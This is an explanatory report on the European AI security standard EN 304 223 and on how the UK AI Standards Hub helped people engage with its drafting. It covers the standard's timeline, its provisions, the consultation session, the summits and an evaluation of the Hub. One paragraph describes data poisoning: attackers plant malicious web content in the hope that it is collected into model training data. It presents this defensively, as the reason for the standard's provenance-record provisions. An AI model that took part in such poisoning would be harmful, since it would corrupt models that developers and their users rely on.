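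### TC SAI and the Hub's ETSI listing

TC SAI, the ETSI committee that wrote the standard, works on defending AI systems from attack, countering attacks that use AI, using AI to strengthen security, and the wider effects of AI on society, according to ETSI's *TC SAI* page. The committee's other documents include a common format for reporting AI incidents and a text on preventing harm from generative AI.

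The Hub's ETSI listing mixes this work with that of other ETSI groups. In one part, a document on AI security in telecoms appears next to a study of AI agents in network slicing (dividing one physical network into several virtual ones) and another on AI in distributed ledgers. The listing also includes older items from the industry group that preceded TC SAI, such as a report on the role of hardware in AI security. The easiest way to pick out the security documents is to look for "Securing Artificial Intelligence" in the title, although both TC SAI and its predecessor used the phrase.

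### From a UK code to a European Norm

EN 304 223 began as a British government document, the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, according to *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a post on the Hub's website by DSIT's Issy Hall. DSIT developed the code with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), building on guidelines that the NCSC had written with its US counterpart, CISA. In *Polish presidency AI workshop*, TC SAI's chair, Scott Cadzow, says the ETSI specification that followed was based on the UK's public consultation on the code.

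| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Before April 2025 | DSIT consults on its code of practice |
| 23 April 2025 | ETSI announces the Technical Specification, TS 104 223 |
| 8 September 2025 | The consultation and national vote on the draft EN open |
| 6 November 2025 | The Hub holds its online session |
| 8 December 2025 | The vote closes and ETSI adopts the EN |
| 14 January 2026 | ETSI announces the EN |
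| 30 September 2026 | Deadline for national bodies to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards |

According to ETSI (2025), the specification has 13 principles and 72 "trackable" provisions across five phases of an AI system's life: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The EN has the same structure. Most of its duties fall on developers, the "system operators" who deploy AI, and the "data custodians" who control the data. It isn't meant for academics whose systems will not be deployed.

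In the text that ETSI (2025) adopted, 49 of the 72 provisions contain at least one "shall" and are therefore requirements. The other 23 use only "should" and are recommendations.

The provisions on public training data show why this matters. In data poisoning, an attacker plants malicious material on websites in the hope that a developer will collect it and train a model on it. Developers may not discover the problem until after training, if at all. The standard therefore requires them to document how they obtained public data, where it came from and how the model uses it. It only recommends that they record the specific source, such as the web address of each page, and the date and time of collection. With those details, if someone later reports that a particular site carried poisoned material in a particular week, the developer can check whether that material is in the training set. A developer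 could meet the requirement with a much vaguer record, which might make the check impossible.

Organisations that want more help can use a companion guide, TR 104 128. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), the guide works through cases such as a hospital chatbot, a fraud detection system and a law firm that combines an open-access language model with confidential case files.

### How the November session worked

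The 90-minute session took place on Zoom. The event page, the AI Standards Hub's *ETSI EN 304 223 (Securing Artificial Intelligence)*, offered limited places, first-come, first-served, and asked people to register only if they could read the listed documents beforehand. DSIT opened by introducing the standard and its place in UK security policy, and a review of the main sections followed. The organisers planned to then use questions and live polls to collect views on the definitions, gaps in the text, and whether organisations could realistically carry out the requirements. Hall spoke, and Sahar Danesh of BSI moderated.

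This was a sensible format for a technical draft. People tend to give more useful comments on a text they have read, and this one was only 16 pages long, so the preparation was manageable. But the format was less suited to newcomers, whom the Hub also hopes to bring in, than to people who already followed AI security. Hall reports that "a range of industry participants" attended. No attendance figure, poll result or summary of the comments appears to be public.

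Formal comments had to go through BSI because it held the UK's vote. BSI also ran a separate listening session. Someone who only answered the polls at the Hub's session may have left nothing on the formal record. Hall writes that the session "facilitated commenting on the draft EN" but doesn't explain how to submit a comment. The post's practical advice is to read the earlier specification and prepare to adopt the standard.

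The session also came late, almost two months into a three-month process, with 32 days left before the vote closed. National consultations can close before the vote does. Slovenia's standards institute, for example, closed its own on 30 November, according to the catalogue page for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026). A company that first heard of the draft from the Hub would have had a few weeks at most to agree a position and submit it.

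### Whether the session changed the standard

No published record links a change in the standard to the session. Hall names no such change. In its account of who contributed, ETSI credits DSIT, the NCSC and the national standards bodies, among others, but doesn't mention the Hub.

The texts suggest that the whole consultation changed very little. The introduction, scope, references and definitions are the same in ETSI's September draft and the adopted version. The 72 provisions in the adopted version have the same wording as those in the specification that ETSI (2025) published in April. The consultation therefore left every requirement as it was, unless the draft altered some of them and the vote then reversed the changes.

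The April specification listed 21 outside documents as necessary for applying it, including OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and a guide to Nvidia's software for controlling chatbot output. In the most noticeable change, made before the session, the September draft moved all of them to a list of optional reading.

Even small errors remained in the adopted text. One provision refers readers to the supply chain clause for details on securing data, and the next refers them to the infrastructure clause for open-source models. The drafters seem to have swapped the two references. A comment pointing this out would have been easy to accept, so either nobody made it or ETSI left minor corrections for a later edition. ETSI adopted the standard on the day the vote closed, which left little time for redrafting in any case.

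The session could still have influenced future versions or extra guidance, but whether it did is unknown. Its stated aims included informing both, and Hall expected what DSIT learned from the BSI session and other events to feed into guidance.

A UK organisation probably had a better chance to shape the wording before ETSI was involved. ETSI's 2026 article reports that the UK code and the earlier guidelines received feedback from hundreds of organisations and from government departments in more than 20 countries. The main choices had been made more than six months before November 2025. The Hub's part also depended on unusual circumstances, since the UK government had written the source document and wanted the standard to succeed, so this case is weak evidence that the Hub could do the same for an IEEE or ITU draft.

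### The summits and the ETSI conference

After the pilot, the AI Standards Hub planned to broaden its international focus and build relationships with multilateral organisations. The most visible results so far are two annual summits.

All three main bodies outside ISO and IEC had speakers at the first event, in London on 17 and 18 March 2025. The AI Standards Hub's programme lists a keynote by Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's Deputy Secretary-General, on the needs and challenges of AI standards, and another ITU speaker on a human rights panel. Jan Ellsberger, ETSI's Director-General, joined the heads or deputy heads of other standards bodies, including ISO, IEC and BSI, to discuss how they work together.

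IEEE's contributions were more specialised. Ravi Subramaniam of the IEEE Standards Association sat on a panel about who should develop good practice for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The other panellists came from the UK's AI Security Institute and two industry groups. Arti Garg, who chairs the working group for P7100, an IEEE project on the environmental impacts of AI, took part in a session on measuring the carbon emissions and water use of foundation models. People who want to join an IEEE project can find out whom to contact from a session like this, but not from the Hub's IEEE 7001 record.

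The second summit, in Glasgow on 16 and 17 March 2026, had a narrower range of standards bodies. ETSI returned, with its Chief Services Officer, Ultan Mulligan, on a panel with IEC, ISO and BSI. The AI Standards Hub lists no speaker from IEEE or ITU. Lamanauskas was on the programme of a separate event at the same venue that afternoon, the AI Standards Hub's *UK Digital Standards Summit*, which DSIT hosted. Ellsberger was due to close that event, which also listed no speaker from IEEE. IEEE's absence is consistent with the lack of any formal link between it and the Hub, but one year's programme isn't enough to show that the two have lost touch, especially as the 2026 theme was putting standards into practice.

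The Glasgow summit also included a workshop on securing AI in critical national infrastructure, run by the Laboratory for AI Security Research. Part of it covered obstacles to applying what the programme called the "upcoming" ETSI and DSIT standard, presumably EN 304 223, although ETSI had adopted that three months earlier. Hall was again among the speakers. The organisers wanted industry, government and academics to identify the most serious obstacles and the best ways to overcome them. Their input could help with guidance or a later edition, but it came too late to change the adopted text.

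Attendance in Glasgow was by invitation, but anyone could watch the free livestream. The Hub has posted recordings of both summits. Remote viewers can learn who works on what, but they miss the conversations during breaks, which may be the main reason to attend.

The Hub also goes to the standards bodies' own events. At ETSI's AI and data conference in February 2026, Paul Duncan of NPL had a 15-minute slot to present the Hub and measurement-based approaches to trustworthy AI. The rest of the session covered the AI work of ITU-T, the European committees and SC 42. Duncan's talk made the Hub known to ETSI's members but didn't contribute to a draft. DSIT had a larger role. Its representative on the ETSI board, Simon Hicks, helped plan the programme and chaired a session on how to get involved in standards, using TC SAI as the example. The conference was free and open to non-members, so a UK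 company interested in ETSI's work could have gained more by attending than by waiting for a Hub event.

### What the pilot evaluation can show

The only published evidence on whether the Hub helps people take part in standards work comes from the 2023 evaluation of its pilot. Taylor and colleagues used a survey and 16 interviews with Hub users, all conducted by DSIT. They also used a questionnaire for DSIT and the three partners, and the partners' monitoring reports. The survey ran from mid-February to mid-March 2023 and drew 29 responses, or 3.34 per cent of the Hub's 869 user accounts.

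The headline finding is that 17 of the 25 people who answered the question (68 per cent) agreed that the Hub was helping the UK's AI community to influence and engage with standards. Three disagreed and five gave the middle score. The reviewers counted any score of 6 or more out of 10 as agreement, so some of the 17 may have been only mildly positive.

The respondents were Hub users who chose to reply, and the reviewers warn that people who had lost interest were less likely to. DSIT had also paid for the Hub, which may have made some interviewees more polite. Nobody surveyed the people who receive comments, such as working group chairs, who could have judged whether the Hub's users were contributing more or better.

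The evaluation has no separate findings for IEEE, ITU or ETSI, though users liked the range of standards bodies in the database. The only standards bodies named in the titles of the pilot's webinars and workshops are ISO, IEC and the European committees CEN and CENELEC. BSI also used some events to encourage newcomers to comment through its own AI committee. The 17 positive answers therefore probably reflect experience with these bodies.

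Satisfaction also isn't evidence that anyone influenced a standard, since a user can enjoy a workshop and learn a great deal without ever sending a comment. A better test would count how many people commented or joined a committee after a Hub event and track what happened to their comments. The Hub's partners were interested in measures of this kind, such as the percentage increase in UK participation.

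Survey respondents considered events that help people give input into standards to be among the three most critical activities, and interviewees asked for more guidance on how the standards bodies work. The reviewers found that users were unsure whether to put resources into participating directly, and suggested that DSIT connect the Hub with UK delegations. The November 2025 session, where DSIT presented and BSI moderated, came close to that suggestion. The survey for DSIT's second evaluation also covers how the Hub supports engagement with standards, but no results appear to be public yet.

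### Choosing a route

The right route depends on which body is writing the document and how far the work has got:

| Aim | Where to go | When |
|---|---|---|
| Understand a draft or meet the people behind it | A Hub event or recording | Early enough to comment elsewhere afterwards |
| Change an ISO or IEC draft, or a European Norm on which BSI votes | BSI | While its consultation is open |
| Change an ETSI specification, or shape a norm from the start | The ETSI committee, as a member or through one | Before the committee approves the text |
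| Change an IEEE draft | The IEEE working group | Before the ballot, if possible |
| Influence an ITU-T Recommendation | The government, an ITU-T member or an open focus group | Before the last call |

A Hub event about a live draft works best as a first step. Attendees should ask who receives formal comments and by what date, then submit theirs in writing, with the clause number and their preferred wording. Waiting for the Hub to organise an event would be unwise, because its *Events* page showed nothing upcoming in June 2026. The vote on EN 304 223 is over, so the place to propose changes is now TC SAI, which gives a contact address for people who want to take part.
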